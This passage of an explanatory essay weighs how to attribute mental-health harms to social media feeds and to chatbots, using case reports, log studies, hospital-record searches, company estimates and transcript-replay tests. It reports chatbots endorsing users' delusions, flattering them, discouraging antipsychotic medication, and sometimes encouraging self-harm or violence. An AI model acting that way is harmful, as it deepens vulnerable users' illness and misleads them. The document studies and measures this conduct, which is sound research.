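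All these designs take one person off a feed while everyone else stays on it. Haidt and Rausch cite a study in which US college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but would have paid to be rid of it if most of their campus left too. If a school's social life has moved online, a pupil who quits alone may be worse off than before. Researchers can test for this by comparing whole schools, as in a British trial of an app for reducing teenagers' social media use, registered as *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (ISRCTN, 2025). Harm of this kind would be diffuse, because it could reach even a pupil who never opened an account and so has no exposure record.

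### The dispute over teenagers

Most participants in these experiments were adults, but the public argument is about children. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in his book *The Anxious Generation* that social media was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is one of his best-known critics.

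Haidt and Rausch emphasize heavy users. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one hour. A relative risk (RR) of 2.65 gives a probability of causation of 62% by the formula (RR − 1)/RR, which is enough for a depressed girl who used social media heavily to prove causation in court.

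The formula is valid only if heavy and light users started with the same risk, but the British comparison covers one age at a single point in time. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book, Odgers (2024) argues that the evidence over time suggests the reverse, that young people who already have mental-health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Odgers writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for effects as large as Haidt suggests and have found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations".

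Haidt and Rausch answer with experiments, in which the direction of cause is clear. They cite a pooled analysis of 32 trials in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, had pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of only 0.088 SD, which chance could explain. Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed very short breaks with longer ones. When other researchers separated them, breaks of under a week made people worse by 0.175 SD, perhaps because of something like withdrawal, and longer breaks made them better by 0.156.

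That is a reasonable objection, but the split came after the results were known, and people who give up social media for a study know they have done so and may expect to feel better. Allcott and colleagues had far more participants and found improvements of 0.04 standard deviations or less in depression and about 0.03 or less in anxiety. Their participants switched from one app to others, which may account for some of the difference.

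Studies that follow children for years can at least show whether social media use or depression came first. Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, combined 153 such studies and found a correlation of 0.09 between social media use and later depression. The studies varied widely, and only about a fifth of the estimates adjusted for how the child was doing at the start. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, Ferguson replied that screen time predicts "barely 1% or less" of mental-health outcomes. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) cites a similar 2019 finding that digital technology explained 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes.

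Percentages like these are easy to misread. Suppose half of a large group of teenagers are heavy users, and that 21% of the heavy users and 15% of the light users are depressed. The correlation is then about 0.08, and heavy use explains 0.6% of the variation in depression. Yet 6 more teenagers are depressed per 100 heavy users than per 100 light users. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* criticizes the field because correlations obscure a risk concentrated in heavy users. The effect in this example should concern a health minister, but because the relative risk is only 1.4, a single teenager still could not prove in court that heavy use caused their depression.

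The invented 6 per 100 is close to a real estimate. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 pupils in Melbourne and compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, the heavier users had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100. Among girls aged 12 and 13 the difference was 10.8, with a wide margin of error (2.7 to 18.9). If these differences are causal, the harm falls much more heavily on some children than the overall average suggests.

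A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, suggests that compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms can worsen each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety.

Official bodies disagree as well. In 2023, the US Surgeon General's office called for policies that further limit children's access to social media. The National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared these two reports with the American Psychological Association's and found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped.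 Differences in which sources each body read may explain the disagreement as much as differences in interpretation.

By late 2026 the two camps were closer on whether social media can hurt a teenager than on whether it explains the decline in a generation's mental health. Odgers had already written that the platforms need considerable reform, but rejected the story of a lost generation in a 2026 talk, summarised in UC Irvine's *Candice Odgers takes on the teen mental health panic with data*. Haidt and Rausch treat the question about a whole generation as the harder one. They point to studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, though fast internet brought much more than social media. Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media. The evidence now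 favours Haidt on the risk to heavy users and to girls in early adolescence, but it does not yet show that social media caused the generation's decline.

Some of the harm on these platforms comes from specific incidents rather than diffuse effects. Haidt and Rausch list sexual extortion, bullying and approaches by predators, and say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents encounter these harms. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. An advance has a sender, a recipient and usually a message, so it can be as traceable as a chatbot's reply if the company keeps the message and hands it over. Most of these harms come from other users rather than from the feed's ranking, though a feature that suggests new contacts may have introduced the two people.

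### Recovering one person's feed

A feed's effect on a few vulnerable people is easier to find if researchers know what those people saw. In a data donation study, users download their own records and give them to researchers. From a TikTok download, a researcher might learn that Colin's first video about surveillance arrived on 14 April, nine days before he searched for the subject, and that such videos then rose from one in 100 to one in 20. With records from several hundred other donors, the researcher could also tell how unusual that was. The download doesn't include the score the app gave each video or the other videos the app considered, so it can't show why the app chose the ones it did.

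Browser extensions can record more. Gauthier and colleagues asked volunteers to run one that saved the first 100 posts in X's ranked feed and the first 100 in its chronological feed. At the start of the study, 784 people did so. Comparing one person's two lists shows which posts the ranking brought in and which it pushed out, which is close to a but-for test of exposure. Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to control what each person saw, and cut the number of hostile posts shown to one group by 91%. Both extensions worked only in desktop browsers, and an extension records nothing from before the user installs it.

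Researchers can also open test accounts and log what the feed serves them. Suppose they create 200 accounts with Colin's age and interests, have half linger on one video about phone tapping and half skip it, then count the surveillance videos each group gets over the following week. The difference shows how strongly the system reacts to a single sign of interest. Colin's own records can't show that, because they don't include what the feed would have served him if he had done the opposite. Test accounts are evidence about the feed's design and what it would probably have shown someone like Colin. But they lack his years of history, and because software runs them, they can't show how the videos affect a person's state of mind.

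The companies hold the fullest records. Allcott and colleagues could use Meta's internal data to check which participants had stayed away, instead of relying on their word. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication, but the study depended on Meta's willingness to run it. Haidt and Rausch describe another experiment, which Meta ran with the research firm Nielsen in 2020. It became public only five years later, through a lawsuit. According to Meta's summary, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage of the company.

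Outsiders can get some of the platforms' data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request it from the largest platforms, and a coroner or a court can examine one user's records, as happened in the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. Haidt has also written with Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher who thinks social media is only one of many causes of teenagers' troubles. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, they complain that the companies keep most of their data to themselves, and they propose surveying teenagers instead. In a pilot survey of 472 teenagers, 42% of TikTok's users blamed the app for lost sleep, compared with 8% of Pinterest's. A survey like this can rank apps, but it can't show what happened to a particular user on a given night.

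Access to the companies' logs would probably do little to make ordinary effects on mood less diffuse. Allcott and colleagues already had internal data, random assignment and a very large sample, and the average effect was still tiny. The logs could help more with rare and severe injuries, which are hard to detect in an average over all users. Suppose again that all 20 of the invented feed's extra injuries fall on 10,000 susceptible users. In an experiment with a million people on the feed and a million off it, the expected count would be 220 injuries against 200, and chance alone produces a gap that large about a third of the time. Among 10,000 susceptible people on each side, the expected count would be 22 against 2, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The companies' logs might identify those people by what they watch, and researchers with access to health records could then count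 their injuries.

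## Clinical case reports and collections of chat logs

Researchers who study feeds started with average effects across many users and have had trouble identifying the individuals affected. For chatbots, doctors first published reports on single patients, some of whom had shared their chat logs, and large-scale counts came later.

A doctor who suspects that a chatbot made someone ill faces much the same problem as one who suspects a side effect of a medicine. When drug-safety reviewers assess a single case, they ask whether the exposure came before the symptoms, whether the patient improved on stopping, whether the symptoms returned on resuming, and whether anything else could explain them. The effects of stopping and resuming matter a lot because they let reviewers compare the same patient with and without the exposure. If a rash clears when someone stops an antibiotic and returns within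 hours of the next dose, most doctors could attribute it to the antibiotic without knowing how common rashes are in other people.

### Four patients

One of the fullest published conversations comes from a case in which drugs probably started the illness. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over six nights, talked to ChatGPT at length, and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. After about a week, he went to an emergency department in England with his partner and a friend. The transcript he later shared begins after the drug use and runs until he was in the emergency department, waiting for the hospital to detain him.

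When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine and advised him on branding his revelations. It also told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts unedited. There is no sign in the transcript that he had asked for flattery, though he may have done so in another chat. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and had been bereaved a few years earlier. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

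The transcript is better evidence about a smaller event, the man's refusal of olanzapine in the emergency department. He named the chatbot's advice as an influence, and the log contains that advice. Even this link is uncertain, because he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots. He might have refused the first time even without the chatbot's encouragement.

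*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months, to well before she fell ill. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

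The girl's chat about ancestors could be linked to the ancestors' voices she heard, though a girl with that interest might have heard them anyway. Doctors tested her extensively and found no underlying physical disease, although Aquilina thinks she probably had a virus. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. The mania cleared within three weeks of treatment, a depressive episode followed about two months after she first came to hospital, and she was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. That later course makes an underlying psychiatric illness more plausible, with the chatbot as one possible trigger.

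The girl recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. Sleep loss is associated with mania, so the chatbot may have harmed her by keeping her awake, regardless of what it wrote. A feed can keep someone awake too. If lost sleep caused the harm, no particular reply in the log was responsible, and an investigator would learn more from the times of the messages than from their content.

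*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis began before his chatbot use. He believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission, and a clinic prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone. After six weeks he had improved little and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. When he raised worries about the medicine, Noah agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The clinicians switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take tablets, and his delusions weakened over about three months.

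That recovery is reasonable evidence that the tablets had failed because he missed doses, but weaker evidence that he missed them because of Noah. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas point out that he may also have skipped doses because he didn't recognise that he was ill. They say a peer-support worker confirmed how much time he spent with the chatbot, but they don't mention reading the log. The safety plan they drew up with him included deleting his chat history, which may have been good for him but also removed the evidence.

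Only one of the four patients is known to have gone back to heavy use. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who took a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. In the log, she presses the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging and that she was not crazy. A psychiatric hospital admitted her hours later, and she recovered within about a week on an antipsychotic.

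Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

| Patient | Order of events | What else changed when chatbot use stopped or fell | After resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his 30s | Drug use, then heavy chatbot use and mania in the same week | No more psychedelics, an antipsychotic for a time, sleeping tablets, hospital care | No return to heavy use reported |
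| Girl of 13 | Chatbot use for three months, then mania | An antipsychotic, sedatives, intensive home treatment | Not reported |
| Man of 19 | Psychosis, then heavy chatbot use | Injections in place of tablets, an in-person support group | Not reported |
| Woman of 26 | Lost sleep, then chatbot use, then psychosis within days | An antipsychotic, no stimulant, hospital care | Delusions returned, but she was also back on the stimulant, short of sleep and off the antipsychotic |

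The third column shows the main difficulty. No doctor would take away a psychotic patient's chatbot and withhold all other treatment to see what happened, so improvement after stopping always has several possible explanations. The case of the man in his 30s comes closest to separating them, but his symptoms did not closely follow either his chatbot use or his medication. He entered a private hospital with raised mood and poor insight although his care plan still restricted chatbots, and then recovered over several weeks without olanzapine.

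The woman's relapse looks like a case of harm returning when exposure resumes, but her second exposure differed from the first. An antibiotic is the same molecule each time, whereas she had used GPT-4o before and now used GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the earlier logs that the chatbot had helped to form her first set of delusions, but judged that the second set arose largely without its encouragement. The same kind of evidence therefore counts for the chatbot's involvement in the first episode and against it in the second. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who had no part in the case, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

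As a test, the man in his 30s gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. One reply to one prompt is weak evidence about either product. A fairer test would give each model the whole preceding conversation many times, as in transcript replay.

The cause was easier to establish for a 60-year-old man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he had bromide poisoning from a health experiment he began after consulting ChatGPT. The diagnosis identified bromide as the cause, so doctors didn't have to weigh it against stress or family history. The remaining question was whether ChatGPT's answer had led him to take it, and a chat log can help answer that. In the other four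 cases, no test connects the conversation to the illness, however much of the conversation survives.

### 391,562 messages from 19 people

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 per person, which is too many for clinicians to read as closely as they can read a single transcript. The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as suicidal thoughts or a claim that the chatbot is conscious. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three previous messages as context. A message usually counted as matching a code if it scored at least 7, but codes about harm required at least 9.

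To check the model, people rated 560 of the messages without seeing its answers. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the model and the human majority, so the model did nearly as well as a person at a task on which people often disagree. Its performance varied a good deal by code, with a kappa of only 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its own abilities.

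Two of the researchers also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed the false alarms for those two codes but could not recover messages the model had missed. The other 26 codes were not checked this way.

The paper's best-known result is that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. One of its charts shows a figure of more than 70%, perhaps because it averages across participants, so that people with the longest logs count no more than the rest. Both figures need careful interpretation because "sycophancy" here covers six codes that differ greatly in seriousness. One of the most common is the reflective summary, which appears in 36% of chatbot messages. The chatbot restates what the user has just said to signal understanding, as therapists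 and polite assistants also do. Another code, which applies to 37.5% of chatbot messages, covers replies that give the user or the conversation grand or historic significance. Doing this so often is much harder to explain as harmless.

One of the 19 participants died by suicide. Across all the logs, participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of these cases, and in 56% it discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help. In about 10% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. That is roughly seven cases, possibly from very few people, so one more log could change the percentage substantially. When participants expressed violent thoughts towards others, the chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. One passage in the paper gives 17% as the share of cases where it encouraged violence,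 which looks like a mix-up of the two figures.

All of these percentages come from people who came forward because they had been hurt. Moore and colleagues recruited them through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support group, and then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Every log therefore contains delusional thinking because of how the sample was selected. The study cannot show how often such conversations happen, or whether sycophancy makes harm more likely, since it has no logs from similar users who stayed well. Moore and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They present the codes as a description of what happened in these logs and warn against using them to tell delusional logs from others.

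Selection is less of a problem for comparisons within the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. When either of them did so, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or the most attached users may have both prompted the affection and stayed longer. The logs do establish that publicly released products gave these replies to real people, which no survey or average could have shown.

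The length of the logs also weakens the claim that a transcript pairs one output with one injury. If half the messages are the chatbot's, the average participant received some 10,000 replies, of which 7,000 or 8,000 were sycophantic by the researchers' definition. A reader can pick out the worst reply, but it is hard to tell whether it mattered more than the accumulated effect of the rest. In this respect the exposure is more like Colin's months of short videos than a single piece of bad advice.

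### 185 accounts without logs

The Human Line Project also collected written accounts. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. Of all 185 accounts, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

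The clinicians found that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in only 50 of the 102 accounts of delusions, which seems low compared with the near-constant affirmation in the 19 logs. The most likely reason is that the writers were describing what had happened to a person, often from memory and often without having read the conversation. The form for relatives had questions about isolation, changes in behaviour and types of harm, but none about how the chatbot had replied, which a transcript does show. The two collections are also not independent, since the same support group contributed to both and some people may appear in each.

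The dates in the accounts are weak evidence that design played a role. Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, the onset of harm clustered between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on past chats. If harm rose when a company changed its product and fell when the company reversed the change, that would resemble the drug reviewers' test applied to a whole population, but these dates can't establish that pattern. The form opened in August 2025, when the preceding months were freshest in people's minds, and Morrin and colleagues note that more people were using chatbots anyway.

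The accounts also cannot show whether chatbots make healthy people ill. The clinicians suspected a first mental illness in 45% of them, but two clinicians reading the same account often disagreed about this (kappa = 0.35). A few paragraphs from a worried spouse rarely give enough detail to establish what the person was like before.

### Searching hospital records

Hospital records include patients who never contacted a support group. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. Of the 73 patients who remained, 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways,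 such as searching for recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. For the other 28, or 0.013% of everyone in the search, the notes described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse.

Bergson and colleagues sorted those 28 by the part the chatbot had played.

| Role | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
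| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The count of zero coauthorship cases probably reflects the researchers' lack of transcripts. Users and chatbots repeatedly built up delusions together in the 19 logs, and it would be odd if that never happened in Tennessee. A reader can recognise coauthorship only by following a conversation back and forth, and these researchers had no conversations to read. A psychiatrist writing up an admission might note that a patient talks to ChatGPT all night and that it agrees with him, which describes an amplifier. Colin's log shows suspicion passing between him and the model for five weeks, so it might count as coauthorship, but someone reading only his hospital notes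 would probably classify the same chatbot as an amplifier.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of patients with neutral chatbot use and 29% of those with delusions about AI alone. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because doctors ask more about recent habits when a patient has no psychiatric history. The chatbot counted as a catalyst for only three patients, so in most cases, according to the notes, symptoms were already under way when the chatbot made them worse.

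A Danish study with a similar method produced a rate about five times as high. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, or 0.07%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the Danish team counted suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania as well as delusions, and did not limit the count to patients with a psychotic disorder. The team also found patients who used chatbots in ways that might be constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Mentions of harm increased over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The researchers say that the study does not document a direct causal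 link.

Both studies can count only what a patient mentioned and a clinician wrote down. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. If doctors at Vanderbilt recorded one case in ten, the true share would be 0.13%. The studies could also overcount, because a note that a chatbot "made things worse" is an opinion about causation, usually from someone who has not seen the chat.

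### Counting users and conversations

Companies can count possible cases without relying on anyone to come forward. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes estimates for all of ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes its estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that an estimated 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. OpenAI cautions that the estimates are rough and that the groups overlap.

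These numbers count people in trouble who used ChatGPT, whatever caused the trouble, but news reports often set them beside a tragic case as if they counted such cases. Any group of 800 million people would include a great many who were psychotic, manic or suicidal in a given week. Colin would be in the 0.07% if his messages showed signs of psychosis, whether the chatbot, the night shifts or a family illness had caused them. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the total, researchers would have to know how many similar people fall ill without it. OpenAI also reports that its changes cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but how many injuries the changes prevented is unknown.

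Anthropic's researchers counted what the chatbot did, which is closer to the question of attribution. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave the user with false beliefs. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. About 1,140 of them (0.076%) were rated severe, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information.

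In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated technical glitches, encounters at work and coincidences of timing as proof that someone was watching or persecuting the user, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Colin's clicking phone would fit this group. The potential for distortion came mostly from Claude endorsing beliefs that users already held or speaking with false confidence about things nobody could know, such as another person's thoughts, and less often from Claude inventing information.

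Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations and regard this as a lower bound, because it misses people who act on a false belief and never return to the chat. A model rated each conversation separately, and nobody checked whether these users later lost a job, fell out with a friend or went into hospital.

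Severe cases are so rare that small rating errors matter a great deal. In checks against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human one on a four-level scale. This standard is generous because it counts a moderate case rated severe as a success. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 of the other conversations as severe, those errors alone would account for 0.05% of conversations, or about two-thirds of the reported rate. The reported rate is probably accurate enough to rule out a true rate of 1%, but not to distinguish 0.03% from 0.08%.

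Three of the large studies arrive at almost the same number, which makes it tempting to treat them as confirming one another.

| Rate | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | ChatGPT users active in a week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, from any cause |
| 0.076% | Claude conversations in a week | Replies with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs |
| 0.07% | Danish psychiatric patients over several years | Notes suggesting that a chatbot had harmed the patient |
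| 0.013% | Vanderbilt mental health patients over more than three years | Notes suggesting that a chatbot had worsened a psychosis |

The match is a coincidence. The first row counts people who may be ill, the second counts risky conversations, and the last two count suspected injuries among people already receiving psychiatric care. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the two figures have different numerators and denominators, so both could be correct whether or not they were close. None of the four figures measures how often chatbots injure their users.

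In Anthropic's study, conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for software development. The rate also rose with signs that the user was vulnerable. Vulnerable people may draw out worse replies, or the messages that reveal their vulnerability may give the model more to agree with. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential for distortion more often than average. A company that trained its model on such ratings without correcting for this could end up rewarding replies that mislead people, much as a feed's formula can reward an alarming post because people reply to it.

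Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. Colin's exchange on 3 May might be one of 76,000 that day. Most of the other users presumably did not end up in hospital, and nobody can tell from the conversations alone which ones did. A single log can therefore describe one case in detail without showing how likely such harm is. Counting all such conversations gives a rate of exposure, but not the number of people injured. A feed company has roughly the same information when it knows how many users watched a certain kind of video.

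To show whether exposure led to injury, researchers need each person's conversations and medical history, both for people who became ill and for people who stayed well. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, where the woman who looked for her brother was treated, also hope to learn from patients' logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Patients' logs alone would leave out the people who stayed well, and for now it is mostly the companies that can find those people.

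## Controlled experiments with chatbots, including replayed transcripts

Researchers cannot observe how Colin's May would have gone with a different chatbot, but they can test how a chatbot's design affects its replies. In a transcript replay, they give a model the earlier part of a real conversation and record what it writes next. To test how the replies affect people, they randomly assign volunteers to different chatbots and check how the volunteers are doing some weeks later.

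### How a replay works

Earlier tests of how models respond to delusions used invented conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used real ones, from 18 of the 19 people whose logs they had collected. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 in which the chatbot clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of these are risky, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. Two are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence.
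2. At each message from the user, they gave the model under test the window up to that point, and the model wrote a reply.
3. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. A score at or above a set cutoff counted as a match.
4. The researchers set the new reply aside, went back to the original text, and repeated the test at the user's next message.

Suppose they replay Colin's conversation of 3 May, and the new model tells him that old phones click. At his next message, the new model receives the original reply about a pattern worth taking seriously instead of its own, followed by Colin's alarmed answer. The replay therefore shows what another model would have said at each point in the conversation Colin actually had, but not what Colin would have done if he had read that old phones click. He might have gone to bed, argued until the model gave in, or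 opened a different chatbot.

Leaving the original replies in place can also make a careful model look worse than it is. By the tenth message, the context includes nine replies that the model might never have written, and Moore and colleagues warn that a model might not reach such a point in its own typical conversations.

The researchers grouped four of the behaviours as delusional: endorsing a delusion, bringing in metaphysical themes, misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience, and misrepresenting its abilities. In the windows they chose for these behaviours, 86.2% of the original replies showed such behaviour. The figure was 50.3% when they reran GPT-4o and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, whose remaining cases were mostly metaphysical talk. The differences were larger for endorsing delusions, the behaviour that matters most for someone like Colin.

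| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

Every model received the same messages from the same users, yet the share of replies that endorsed a delusion ranged from about 1% to 62%. This is good evidence that whether a delusional user gets delusional replies depends on the chatbot. The differences come from how the companies built their models, but they don't follow a simple trend. GPT-4o gave more delusional replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo. When one user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it has no feelings, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 replied that the user had succeeded.

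Replies also got worse as conversations got longer. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when it received only the window, and in 41.1% when it also received the 350 messages before it. Some of that increase may come from a change in the sample, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages. But Moore and colleagues also estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of what the chatbot had already said. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about the same amount. The 350 messages are a small fraction of the average log in the study.

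### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, so its drop from 86.2% to 50.3% needs explaining. Part of the reason is that the researchers wanted examples of harmful behaviour, so they chose the windows where they found the most of it.

This kind of selection is misleading because a chatbot's replies are partly random. Suppose a model has an even chance of endorsing Colin's suspicion at each of ten points in a window. About one window in 18 will contain eight or more endorsements by chance. If researchers keep only those windows, the original replies will show an endorsement rate of about 82%, while a rerun of the same model will show about 50%.

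The invented numbers are close to the real ones, but that doesn't prove the real gap is due to luck. Moore and colleagues queried each model only once at each point, so their data can't show how much a model's replies vary from one try to the next.

The rerun also used a different system from the one the users had. About a quarter of the original replies came from models that the researchers couldn't identify, and about 8% came from GPT-5. The rerun used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while some users may have talked to the version that OpenAI later acknowledged was too sycophantic. The rerun also left out ChatGPT's system prompt and any stored memories. Moore and colleagues think it may therefore underestimate how often deployed chatbots behave this way.

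If selection explains most of the gap, GPT-4o's typical behaviour in these conversations was closer to 50%, and the original replies were worse than usual. If the missing memories and instructions explain most of it, the product that people used was worse than the model inside it, and a replay of the model alone would understate the company's responsibility. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying passages picked at random from the same logs. Random picking would rule out selection, so any remaining gap would come from differences between the systems.

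### What a replay could prove about a single reply

Colin's sister wants to know about the 3 May reply about a pattern worth taking seriously. Suppose the company still has the model as it ran that night, the system prompt, and the memory note that Colin worried about his neighbours. An investigator replays the exchange 1,000 times with the note and 1,000 times without it. The model endorses his suspicion in 600 of the replays with the note and 150 of those without it.

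The formula for the probability of causation also applies here, with the reply in place of the injury. The note accounts for 450 of the 600 endorsements, so there is at least a 75% chance that Colin would not have received that endorsement without it. This is a lower limit because the note might also have prevented some endorsements. The investigator decides which runs include the note, which removes the usual problem of confounding.

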